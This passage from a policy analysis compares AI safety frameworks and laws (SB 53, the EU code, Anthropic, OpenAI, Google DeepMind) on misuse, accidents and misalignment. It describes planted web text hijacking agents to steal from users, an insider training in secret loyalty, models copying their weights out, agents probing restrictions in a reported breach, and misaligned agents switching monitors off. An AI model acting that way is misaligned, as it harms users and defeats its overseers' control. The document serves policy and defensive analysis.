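A developer would learn more about the lobbyist than about the untrustworthy adviser from a test of this kind. Explicit steering resembles an order to deceive. Less direct steering comes closer to unprompted manipulation, but the model is still responding to what researchers told it. Neither condition reproduces months of advice to a minister who has come to trust the model. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for manipulative models, partly because the harm develops slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning applies better to mass persuasion than to a model that misleads a few officials before an urgent decision.

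OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release has the same limitation, because one slanted briefing may look like reasonable advice.

The companies can answer that the missing tiers may be in the full frameworks they send to the AI Office, which outsiders can't check. Other laws also cover part of the harm. The AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and rules on bribery, lobbying and elections may apply to the lobbyist. Most of these laws are harder to apply to the unprompted adviser because no person ordered the deception. Anthropic has no manipulation threshold, but its misalignment threshold is useful for that case. It calls for evidence that models lack the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users" once the risk becomes harder to rule out, but only where the result could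 make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

### Hijacked agents and disloyal insiders

SB 53 treats the hijacked agents more strictly than the supervised hackers, although a criminal starts both attacks. Once the criminal has planted the text, nobody watches the agents that read it, so when they take their users' money, they fit the clause on theft without meaningful supervision. They also arguably evade their users' control. It remains unclear whether thefts from many accounts form a single incident, but the argument for counting them together is fairly good because one web page caused them all.

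Google DeepMind's misuse definition covers threat actors who use a deployed model's "critical capabilities". Emptying a bank account through an agent that already has the password takes no advanced hacking skill, so the model might be below every threshold. Anthropic's misalignment threshold includes systems that could commit sabotage if someone deliberately directed them to. That threshold would cover planted text that made Anthropic's own research agents act against the company, but not planted text that made an agent steal from ordinary customers.

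The misuse label doesn't reliably indicate the right safeguards either. Checking the user's identity doesn't help when the user is the victim, and the criminal may never have had an account. Limiting what the agent can do would help more, for instance by requiring the user to approve each payment. Google DeepMind includes limits of this kind in its list for misalignment and automated research, but not in its examples for misuse. Those examples are not exhaustive, so the company could still use such limits against misuse, but a developer that worked only from the examples might overlook the most useful measure.

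Fraud and computer crime laws apply to whoever planted the text. They may not help the victims much if the criminal is abroad. A bank might also argue that the payment was authorised, since the customer had given the agent access.

The disloyal insider is hard to classify as a loss of control in the ordinary sense, because one person still controls the model even though the developer has unknowingly lost control of it. SB 53 handles this case relatively well because its test is whether a model evades the control of "its frontier developer or user". A secretly loyal model evades its developer's control, even if the rogue employee is also one of its users.

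Anthropic has the clearest coverage among the three developers. At its highest threshold, the developer should argue that nobody has "deliberately or inadvertently" trained the models to have dangerous goals. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders, and for training data that doesn't match the model's intended character. These searches are a direct way to look for the employee's secret training run.

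Protection against insiders could arrive late. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it then applied to models that could help with biological weapons. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, while a jailbreak could give access to many people. That comparison makes sense for theft, but a single employee is enough to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Anthropic's misalignment threshold now addresses some of this risk earlier, although the requirement to guard against insiders with the highest access is still tied to the automated research threshold.

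Google DeepMind relies on ordinary staff controls against most insider misuse, but it also recommends security measures that could catch this insider. At level 2+, these include teams that look for insider risks and reviews of training data for tampering. At level 3, it adds measures to prevent anyone from having access alone. OpenAI screens its staff and monitors for unusual activity, and the EU chapter requires protection against insider threats. In these schemes the case falls mainly under security, so a team that studies what a model might do may never examine it unless the security team finds the tampering first.

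SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so a contractor who saw the insider's changes would have less reason to report them.

### Harms without one event or one model

The small losses total $2 billion, but SB 53 would exclude them even if a court treated them as a single incident, because bad advice isn't one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists.

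OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deliberately leaves out harms that build up slowly. It tracks only risks of instantaneous or irremediable harm, on the reasoning that people can notice and correct slower harms. This is often true of bad financial advice, because customers complain and the developer can change the model. The reasoning is less convincing when each victim loses only a little and has no reason to connect the loss with the model. Anthropic leaves lesser harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind leaves them to its other responsibility practices.

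Of the schemes, only the EU chapter has a plausible place for these losses, among the further risks that signatories must look for. The chapter's reach depends partly on computing power, because the AI Office presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used at least 10^25 computing operations. ALLAI criticises this limit because a smaller model could also cause widespread harm, for example if someone adapted it to produce manipulative content. Consumer law may be more useful for small losses than any rule about frontier models, because it applies to sellers regardless of how much computing power they used. But few people will sue over $1,000 unless they can join a group claim or a public authority acts for them.

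The clash between agents is harder to assess in advance, because each developer can test its own model and find nothing wrong. The shortage appears only when the agents interact. A company could include copies of its own agent in its tests, but it can't easily reproduce its competitors' unreleased updates or the prompts and tools their customers use.

SB 53's definition depends on whether "a frontier model" did one of the listed things. A developer only has to contribute materially to the harm, so several companies could share responsibility for one disaster. But if none of their agents attacked a computer, committed a listed crime or evaded control, the definition doesn't apply to any of them. Google DeepMind mentions structural risks, but connects them with automated AI research, not electricity markets.

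The EU chapter lists poor coordination and collusion between AI systems as sources of risk. Signatories should therefore consider clashes between agents, but no rule requires anyone to test all the companies' agents together. ALLAI welcomes the chapter's principle of cooperation, under which signatories recognise that safety requires work with licensees, downstream providers, researchers and civil society. Cooperation could help developers share logs after a failure. A market operator can act more directly because it sees every bid and can suspend trading. Energy regulators may therefore be better placed than AI developers to prevent the shortage.

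### Can other law fill the gaps?

General laws have an advantage over the frameworks because a court can award damages for the hospital error without deciding whether it was a capability problem, an accident or misalignment, and without anyone having listed the risk in advance. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers and hospitals a reason to prevent harm. California relied on general laws when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, even though SB 53 was already in force.

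The arguments for relying on other law are strongest when one company sells a product for a known purpose and injures someone it can compensate. They weaken as the harm grows. A company cannot pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, so the threat of damages stops influencing its decisions long before harm reaches the scale that OpenAI calls severe. Victims may also struggle to prove what happened inside a model. In the case of the clashing agents, they would have to show which of several properly working systems was at fault.

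Computer crime law has the opposite weakness. It deals well with people who mean harm, but it generally requires a person with the necessary knowledge or intent, so there may be nobody to convict if an agent breaks into a system on its own initiative. SB 53 covers that attack, and criminal law covers hackers who stay in charge of the model. Together they assign responsibility fairly well, but they do not require developers to assess how much their models help those hackers, unless the developers have promised to do so or signed the EU code.

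Other laws can fill gaps only if they remain in force. SB 53 pre-empts certain rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, but only those adopted by cities, counties and similar bodies. Congress could also pre-empt state law. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that any federal pre-emption should cover only specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and leave other state statutory and common-law claims alone. Under that approach, a narrow federal definition of catastrophic risk would do little harm to the patients in the hospital case. If the same definition came with a broad pre-emption clause, they could lose their claims without gaining another remedy.

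### Narrow scope as a choice

The developers give reasons for leaving some risks out of their frameworks. Anthropic wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and not to grow with every legal obligation. This keeps attention on dangers such as engineered pandemics, which few other institutions are prepared for. A framework that also covered every faulty dosing system might turn into a long checklist. Google DeepMind similarly says its framework complements other safety practices. But this argument depends on the quality of those practices, which don't necessarily include the thresholds, formal safety arguments and published results that let outsiders criticize a framework.

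SB 53 is narrow partly because of political compromise. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's supporters also had to answer critics who thought the evidence was too limited to justify regulation and feared that early rules would hold back innovation. The committee describes the bill as a light-touch approach based on transparency.

Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks SB 53 is too weak even for the risks it covers. The group calls the act a good first step but objects that it has no minimum standard for safeguards and no systematic way to verify compliance. In the group's reading, a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under the act to reduce it. The company must follow its own framework, but it can publish a weaker one with a justification. Clear coverage under SB 53 therefore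 gives less protection than the "yes" in the table might suggest.

The group mainly worries that Congress might copy the act. California's legislature meets every year and could add supervised cyberattacks to the act fairly quickly, while Congress can take years to correct a law even when most members agree on the change. The group therefore wants a federal agency to be able to update which developers, safety measures and incidents the law covers. The agency could then respond to new kinds of harm, but developers would be less certain of their duties.

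Critics of the EU chapter focus on who makes the decisions. ALLAI welcomes the removal of an earlier division between "selected" and "other" risks, which it thought made fundamental rights secondary, but it still objects that companies define their own tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. Papadatos also sees company discretion as a weakness, but thinks fixed limits are difficult to set while the science is young.

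ALLAI says that no systemic risk can be acceptable, while Papadatos points to aviation, where regulators accept a very small risk and state how small it must be. His position is more workable for the hospital error, since no hospital can eliminate dosing mistakes, with or without AI. ALLAI's objection is stronger for manipulation, where the developer may be choosing an acceptable level of influence over the officials who regulate it.

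## Which safeguards and reports are required twice?

A framework may require the same safeguard under several risk categories, and several authorities may ask for a report on the same model. Repeated safeguards usually add less work than they appear to, because a company can build one safeguard and count it under each category. Repeated reports are harder to combine because California requires a public document and the EU requires a much more detailed one.

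### One safeguard, several causes

Much of the repetition is deliberate. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends "similar measures" for novel weapons as for known ones, but to a higher standard. For automated research, it recommends those same measures and the ones for misaligned systems. Three of the four rows include protection against theft of the model weights. A developer that met the standard for automated research would already have most of what the other rows require.

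The table compares the main safeguards by cause. The entries are inferences from how each measure works.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Misalignment | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | Stops thieves and spies | Stops a model copying itself out | Prevents or reveals a leak |
| Monitoring | Finds people seeking dangerous help | Finds unauthorised actions by the model | May catch a destructive mistake |
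| Limits on who can use the model | Keep dangerous abilities from unvetted people | Little effect | Can exclude untrained users |
| Limits on what the model can reach | Reduce what a hijacked agent can do | Reduce what a misaligned agent can do | Reduce the damage from an error |
| Refusal training | Makes dangerous help harder to get | Little effect if nobody asks for the harm | Little effect |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | Leaves less for a criminal to use | Leaves less for the model to use | Little effect |
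| Isolated test environments | Limit what an insider can do with a model under test | Contain the model | Contain its mistakes |
| Staff controls | Make it harder for an insider to act alone | Stop an agent that has one employee's credentials | A second person may notice an error |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes removing dangerous knowledge from a model as a common type of safeguard. Developers can filter the training data or make the model "unlearn" material after training.

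"Access limits" can mean limits on who uses a model or on what the model can do. Vetting users does nothing about a model that misbehaves for a trustworthy customer. Preventing an agent from making payments helps whether a criminal has hijacked the agent, the agent has the wrong aims, or it has misread an invoice. Two developers could therefore both report that they "restrict access" but be protected against different risks.

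Protection against accidents is mostly a by-product of these safeguards. An isolated environment will contain a destructive error during testing, but it doesn't protect a hospital whose dosing model misreads a unit.

### Thieves, insiders and escaping models

An outside thief, a disloyal employee and a model trying to escape would all have to move the same very large files out of the company. OpenAI's governance framework lists several controls on those files, but they don't work equally well against all three.

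OpenAI encrypts its model weights in storage and in transit, so a thief who copies a disk without the key gets nothing usable. Encryption gives less protection against an engineer whose job requires the key, or against a model that takes over a machine where someone has decrypted its weights to run it.

OpenAI's access controls include approval by more than one person, so an employee can't copy the model weights alone, and neither can a thief or an AI agent with one stolen password. But an agent that had collected enough credentials might satisfy the rule by itself. This is a realistic concern, because OpenAI's agents gained access to many of the company's stored secrets during the Hugging Face incident.

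Limits on outgoing data work against all three risks, whereas background checks only work on people. OpenAI runs models in isolated environments and restricts their outgoing connections by default. A narrow connection slows copying of the weights, whether a person or the model starts it, and gives the security team more time to notice. It may also stop an employee about to upload the weights to the wrong place.

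The EU code lists AI models among the insider threats a company must guard against. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", a phrase that more naturally means people and organisations. A model that copied its own weights out would still fall under the act's separate requirement on models that circumvent oversight during internal use.

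One security programme can meet all these requirements, but the developer needs different evidence for each threat. It can hire hackers to test whether someone could steal the model. To find out whether the model could escape, the developer has to test the model itself, ideally in a scenario that gives it a reason to try.

The strictest risk category sets the security standard for the rest. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 on the RAND scale for both novel weapons and automated research, so one upgrade would serve both. The level depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, so developers inside such a regime wouldn't need to protect their model weights from one another. If governments agreed on common rules, some companies might need less security.

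Even perfect protection of the weights does not prevent distillation, in which someone copies many of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In a legislative proposal from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) asks developers to monitor for this as well.

### What the 20% covers

Monitoring has the clearest resource requirement of any safeguard in the table. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring system added "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computing a model needs to produce its output, as opposed to the computing used to train it.

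The 20% overhead applies only to the inference being monitored, so The Next Web's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" is an overstatement. If that inference took up a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring it would need another 5% of the total. OpenAI has not disclosed the real share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The overhead is also less than 20% of a whole reinforcement learning run, because such a run includes computing that isn't inference.

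The monitoring has covered all of Astra's work with tools since August 7, in addition to reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. The 20% figure is a rough overall estimate because the cost varies substantially by workload. A spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers.

The system first uses small detectors to monitor the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text in which a model writes. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

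The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI built the system mainly to watch its models, but data theft by a model would look much the same if an employee had ordered it, and destructive behaviour might be a mistake. The system therefore gives some protection against misuse, accidents and misalignment. It doesn't replace customer monitoring, because the warning signs there may be spread across many accounts.

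### Why Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Anthropic, the document describes the company's capability tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI divides its two frameworks in a similar way.

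| Framework | Purpose | Main risks | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | The most severe, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 and other legal duties | Cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control | SB 53's: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
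| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 and the EU code | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

Differences in scale explain much of the split. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but fall far below the threshold of either voluntary framework. Anthropic could lower its threshold to match the law, but that would widen a policy it wants to keep narrow.

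OpenAI gives two further reasons. First, it wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. Second, the legal framework applies only to models that meet the statutory computing thresholds. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on these thresholds, so it could cover a smaller model with dangerous abilities that the legal framework would miss.

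Keeping separate documents probably has a legal advantage as well, because SB 53 penalises large developers that break their published frameworks. A company can put its more ambitious plans in a voluntary document and set targets it might miss without obviously risking a fine. SB 53 still bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, including in the voluntary document. OpenAI also refers readers of its legal framework to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases, so California could argue that the appendix is part of the binding document.

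OpenAI's two frameworks share several thresholds, so the company will probably have to revise both when it finishes rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Keeping two frameworks also makes the companies harder for outsiders to assess, since someone who read only Anthropic's voluntary policy would conclude that the company had no framework for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's combined legal framework still assigns responsibility to two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for it in the EU, where its own board oversees systemic risk.

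### The EU and Californian reports compared

Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must write a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each model with systemic risk, although one report can sometimes cover several models. The equivalent in SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA) is called a transparency report.

| Item | EU model report | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|
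| Reader | The AI Office; a public summary where necessary | The public |
| When due | Before the model goes on the market | Before or at release |
| Basic facts | Architecture, training method and data, versions, capabilities and propensities | Release date, languages, types of output, the developer's website and a way to contact it |
| Use | Past and expected uses, including in developing other models | Intended uses and general restrictions |
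| Risk assessment | Detailed results, with samples from the tests | Summary of assessments and results* |
| Reasons for release | Why the risks are acceptable, and when that would cease to be true | No separate item |
| Safeguards | Safety and security mitigations | Other steps taken under the developer's framework* |
| Outside evaluators | Their reports, or reasons for having none | Extent of their involvement* |
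| Updates | When the case for accepting the risks weakens; normally every six months for the most capable models | A new report for a substantially modified version |

*Large developers only.

The EU report contains most of what California requires, and OpenAI treats the two as one document under different names. A company can sensibly write the EU report first and base the Californian report on it. It would have to add minor items such as supported languages and remove whatever it can't make public. Under SB 53, it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

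The risks covered also differ. California's definition leaves out manipulation and supervised cyberattacks, so an assessment written only for California would be too narrow for the EU.

California requires more paperwork for internal use than the EU does, because large developers must regularly send the state confidential summaries. The EU report covers a model's use in developing other models, but it is due only when the model goes on the market. If a model stays inside the company for months, the Californian summary may be the only one of these reports that an authority receives.

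Voluntary policies add more reports, such as Anthropic's regular risk reports. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Safeguards Reports on how the company designs its protections and checks that they work.

### Rules that limit repetition

A signatory of the EU code can refer to information it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating it. It can also reuse earlier work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has been through the full process. Such a model is exempt from both outside evaluation and the six-monthly update. The signatory can also skip that update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the existing model hasn't changed.

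Developers may interpret the last exception differently. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, applies it only if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its setup allows it to do) are all unchanged. OpenAI's framework mentions only capabilities. Suppose further training made a model more willing to deceive its overseers but no more capable. METR's wording would still require the six-monthly update. OpenAI's would let the company skip that update unless the company noticed the change and concluded that its case for accepting the risk had been materially weakened, which would require an update at any time.

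A developer can meet SB 53's transparency report requirement by publishing the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. Many developers already publish system cards with new models to report on tests and safeguards, so this part of the law may require them to do little more than add a few items.

The act's other provision, on incident reports, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance with reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require it to report to California. A developer that makes this declaration and then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. The provision doesn't cover frameworks or transparency reports, and California can't use it to accept a report made under the EU code.

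Companies can partly merge the two sets of requirements themselves. METR's template combines the EU code and SB 53 in one framework and marks which passages come from each. METR relies partly on SB 53's requirement that developers explain how they incorporate international standards. When it revised the August 2025 template in November to account for SB 53, it added a section on risk reports for internal use. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either set of rules.

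### Evidence on costs

The available figures cover safeguards and investigations, not the cost of complying with SB 53 or the EU code. OpenAI says that securing its research environments took substantial engineering work and involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI would have had good reason to investigate the breach even without a reporting law.

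SB 53 seems to have added little new safety work for Anthropic, judging by the company's own account. Anthropic says that much of its Frontier Compliance Framework evolved from practices it had followed for years, and that the law made voluntary transparency mandatory. For such a company, the extra work would be mainly legal review and record-keeping. A developer that had never written a framework or tested for these risks would have much more to do.

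### Proposals for a common scheme

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, addressed mainly to the US federal government, has four risk categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate or amplify the other three. This list differs from all the existing ones. It includes cyberattacks, which Anthropic's voluntary policy does not, and leaves out manipulation and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the EU code covers.

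The law would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. These developers would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The revenue threshold resembles California's, but California counts all of a company's revenue.

Anthropic recommends following the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. If Congress copied that wording in full, the cyber category would refer to offensive cyber operations in general, but the definition would exclude attacks that people supervise.

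Under the proposal, companies would publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a system card for each generally available model that is materially more capable or less well protected than earlier ones. They would need fewer system cards than the transparency reports required by California's SB 53, which applies to every new or substantially modified model. But they would also have to certify their compliance each year and engage an independent evaluator, so their total work might well increase.

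The proposal would not automatically replace state rules. Anthropic thinks Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and even then only narrowly. California could use its power to designate the federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own, but it might decline because Anthropic's version sets only a 15-day deadline and has no counterpart to California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Anthropic's version is stricter than SB 53 about stolen weights, since a theft would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

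In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, OpenAI also supports "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability. In its scaling policy, Anthropic asks countries to align their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Shared standards of evidence would probably save more work than shared categories. A company can easily file one test under two headings, but it would have to run two tests if California and the EU disagreed about what counts as a good one.

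## Should the three causes be analysed together or apart?

A developer can assess misuse, accidents and misalignment separately, each with its own specialists and tests, or it can start from a harm, such as a blackout, and consider every cause at once. Google DeepMind's framework is closer to the separate approach, and the EU chapter to the joint one. The nuclear power industry has faced a similar choice for decades, because both accidents and sabotage can release radioactive material.

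### The case for separate analysis

The argument for keeping the causes apart has three premises:

- **Evidence.** A developer can judge misuse largely from what a model can do, but misalignment also requires evidence of what the model tends to do.
- **Adaptation.** Attackers change their methods to get around safeguards, so failure rates from accidents do not carry over to attacks.
- **Secrecy.** Some information about threats must stay secret, while information about accidents is most useful when people share it.

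The premise about evidence relies on the safe assumption that, among millions of users, somebody will want to cause harm, so a developer mainly needs to know how much its model could help that person. But the developer can't assume that the model has harmful aims of its own, so it has to look for them. Even capability tests can differ between risks. Google DeepMind tests cautiously because outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. For AI research, it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than the company itself, so it also uses records of how much its models have sped up its own work.

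This difference is smaller than it first appears. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, an assessment of misuse also depends on the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. And when a model is weak, its lack of capability can be enough to rule out misalignment risk too. A model that can't hack can't break into a power company, whether a criminal orders it to or it tries on its own. One set of tests can then cover both causes, provided the model isn't deliberately underperforming. The premise is therefore strongest for very capable models such as Astra. It is also strong for accidents, because a model with no hacking skill can still delete the wrong database.

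*The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by a group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, makes a similar point about adaptation. It distinguishes unintended events, such as earthquakes, burst pipes and human mistakes, from deliberate acts by people who intend to get around a plant's protection. Analysts often estimate the probability of accidents but find it difficult to do the same for attacks. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can study the plant first. Likewise, a monitor for AI misuse that missed 5% of attacks in testing might miss nearly all of them once attackers find and share a method that works.

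But adaptation only separates accidents from the other two causes. It doesn't separate misuse from misalignment. The agents in the Hugging Face breach also looked for ways around their restrictions. A misaligned model can probe a safeguard much as a criminal does, and training can teach it to evade a monitor even if it never plans to. Ordinary failure rates also matter for attacks, because they determine how often the safeguards are working when an attack comes.

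The nuclear experts recommend sharing most safety information openly, so that one plant's accident doesn't happen again at another, but restricting most security information to a small group. An AI developer has similar reasons to publish how an agent came to delete a customer's files, and to withhold a jailbreak that still works or the missing steps in making a pathogen.

The IAEA report also describes exceptions in both directions, since a detailed accident analysis might show a terrorist how to damage a plant, and the public may need some general information about security. In misalignment research, a description of how a model evaded its monitor could likewise help a criminal evade it. The need for secrecy therefore depends more on the particular detail than on the cause of the risk. That need justifies limiting who sees the evidence, but the team studying accidents can still learn that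 a filter is unreliable without seeing the prompts that defeat it.

### The case for joint analysis

Misuse, accident and misalignment share many capabilities and safeguards, so separate teams may test the same monitor three times. A more serious problem with analysing them apart is that one cause can lead to another. At Anthropic, for example, a wrong setting removed filters against misuse. At OpenAI, a test of how much a model could help hackers led to a breach by the model itself.

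Separate teams can also leave a mixed case uncovered, because each can reasonably assume that another team is responsible for it. The hijacked agents, which follow a criminal's hidden instructions, are one example. The misuse team may look only at customers, and the customer here is honest. The misalignment team may look only for a model with the wrong aims and leave outside criminals to the security team. The security team may protect only the company's own computers, while the agent runs on the customer's.

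A joint team doesn't automatically solve this. With three causes, each harm has seven possible combinations: each cause alone, three pairs, and all three together. The EU's four specified risks would produce 28 combinations, even before accounting for different kinds of attacker or model. Analysts would have to choose which to study, and they might pick the dramatic cases and neglect ordinary mistakes. Schemes that already consider several causes together still give accidents little attention.

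### A worked example

Suppose a company has two barriers against attacks. A monitor misses 5% of them, and a second barrier misses 10% of those that get past the monitor. The share that succeeds is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Now suppose that an error leaves the monitor off 2% of the time, which is about a week a year. During that week only the second barrier works, so 10% of attacks succeed. If attacks arrive evenly through the year, the overall share is

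0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.49% + 0.20% = 0.69%.

The week-long outage raises the success rate by 38%, and 29% of all successful attacks happen during that week. A misuse analysis that tested the barriers only with both working would put the success rate at 0.5% and miss the effect of the outage. That rate would double if the monitor were off a little over 5% of the time, or 19 days a year.

The result also depends on how attackers behave and whether the barriers fail independently:

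| Situation | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Both barriers always on | 0.5% |
| Monitor off 2% of the time, attacks spread evenly | 0.69% |
| Attackers notice the outage and strike only then | 10% |
| Monitor always on, but every attack that fools it also fools the second barrier | 5% |

Attackers who can tell when the monitor is off do twenty times better than originally estimated. A misaligned agent that can switch the monitor off does just as well, because it can choose when the monitor is off. Both cases combine an accident or misalignment with the adaptation that advocates of separate analysis emphasise.

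The last row of the table shows that if both barriers rely on the same AI model to recognise an attack, one trick may defeat both, even when both are running. In this example, this shared weakness would matter far more than a week without the monitor. A company should therefore check whether its barriers fail together before it spends heavily on keeping each one running.

Advocates of separate analysis can reasonably reply that a careful misuse team would ask how often the monitor is off and include the answer in its own calculation. It would need figures from the team that investigates faulty settings, but the two teams wouldn't have to merge. The example supports sharing information about safeguards more clearly than it supports combining the analyses.

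### When safeguards conflict

Some measures reduce one risk but increase another. A misuse team that works alone may not notice the increase. The entries below are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Helps against | Could worsen |
|---|---|---|
| A version of the model that rarely refuses, for testing | Misuse: shows how much help an attacker could get | Misalignment during the test; misuse if someone steals the version |
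| Strict filters on dangerous subjects | Misuse | Accidents: a doctor treating a poisoning may not get an answer in time |
| A remote switch that stops every copy of a model | Misalignment | Misuse: an attacker could use the switch to disable hospitals that rely on the model |
| An AI monitor with access to all internal work | Misuse and misalignment | Misalignment, if the monitor itself has the wrong aims |
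| Secrecy about how filters work | Misuse | Accidents: fewer employees can recognise a wrong setting |
| Training a model to refuse harmful orders even from its developer | Misuse by insiders | Misalignment: the model may resist a legitimate correction |

The Hugging Face breach is a real example of the conflict in the first row. The test could not have served its purpose with the refusals in place, but OpenAI could have compensated for their absence with stronger isolation and its usual monitoring. Anyone reviewing the plan for its effect on misalignment would have had reason to ask what would stop the agents if the isolation failed.

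Other conflicts involve a choice about who bears the risk. Stricter filters may prevent a rare attack with thousands of victims but delay help for a few people every day. A misuse team has little reason to count those delays, and a customer service team may not know how likely the attack is. Someone has to compare the two harms, even if different people estimate them.

### Safety and security at nuclear power plants

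The nuclear industry treats safety (preventing accidents) and security (preventing theft, sabotage and other malicious acts) as separate fields with different specialists and methods. Security staff often have a police or military background, while most other plant staff don't.

Many measures serve both safety and security. A reactor's containment building keeps radioactive material in after an accident and also protects the reactor from an attack. But a measure that helps one can hinder the other. A barrier that slows intruders can also slow the fire brigade, and guards may have to avoid shooting towards critical safety equipment. In one of the IAEA report's examples, cutting the power to an area for maintenance may also switch off its surveillance system, a problem similar to Anthropic's missing filters.

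The experts recommend that each plant put safety and security under a single management structure, consult specialists from both fields about changes, and hold joint emergency exercises, but they do not recommend merging the two disciplines. When a conflict is unavoidable, managers should choose the option with the lowest overall risk to the public. The experts also presume that the acceptable level of risk is the same whether an accident or an attack causes the harm, so analysts can use different methods but must meet a common standard.

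The United States made the link a legal duty in 2009. Under the NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), a rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission known as 10 CFR 73.58, a reactor operator must:

- assess and manage possible harm to safety and security before it changes the plant, its conditions or its security
- include both planned changes and unexpected ones, such as maintenance, new procedures and restrictions on access
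- tell the appropriate staff about any conflict and take steps to compensate for it

The rule requires operators to check whether a change made for one purpose would damage the other. This is much easier than a combined calculation of risk, which the rule doesn't require.

The wording may soon change. In March 2026 the NRC extended the rule to reactors licensed under its new framework for advanced designs. Three months later, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing the rule with a shorter duty elsewhere. Operators would still have to evaluate and manage changes so that neither safety nor security suffers, but the regulation would no longer list the types of change or the steps for handling a conflict, which the commission considers better suited to guidance. The proposal was probably not final by late October, because *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor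 Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) then described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the same executive order.

International work on nuclear safety and security has become more coordinated. The IAEA used to publish its safety and security reports separately, according to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*, but its advisory groups on the two subjects then issued a joint report, IAEA (2023). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation supports a combined approach that also covers an accident and sabotage happening together. It suggests measures that help with both, such as more secure emergency power supplies.

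### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A reactor has no aims, so nuclear safety has no real equivalent of misalignment. The nearest match is a disloyal employee, and measures against human error can also make it harder for an insider to do harm. But a plant can check an employee's background. Two employees are also unlikely to share the same hidden motive, while a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same fault.

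Nuclear safety is also a narrower problem, because the experts could concentrate on preventing one main outcome, a large release of radioactive material, from a reactor inside a containment building at a fixed site. An AI model can contribute to a biological attack, a blackout or a manipulated election, often on computers that its developer doesn't control, and no single barrier contains all of these.

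Governments do more of the threat assessment in nuclear power as well. The state typically defines a "design basis threat", the attack that an operator must be able to withstand, and can use secret intelligence to do so. It also prepares to send help if the attackers are too strong for the operator. The EU chapter sets a minimum for which attackers an AI developer's security must stop, but developers mostly define their own threats.

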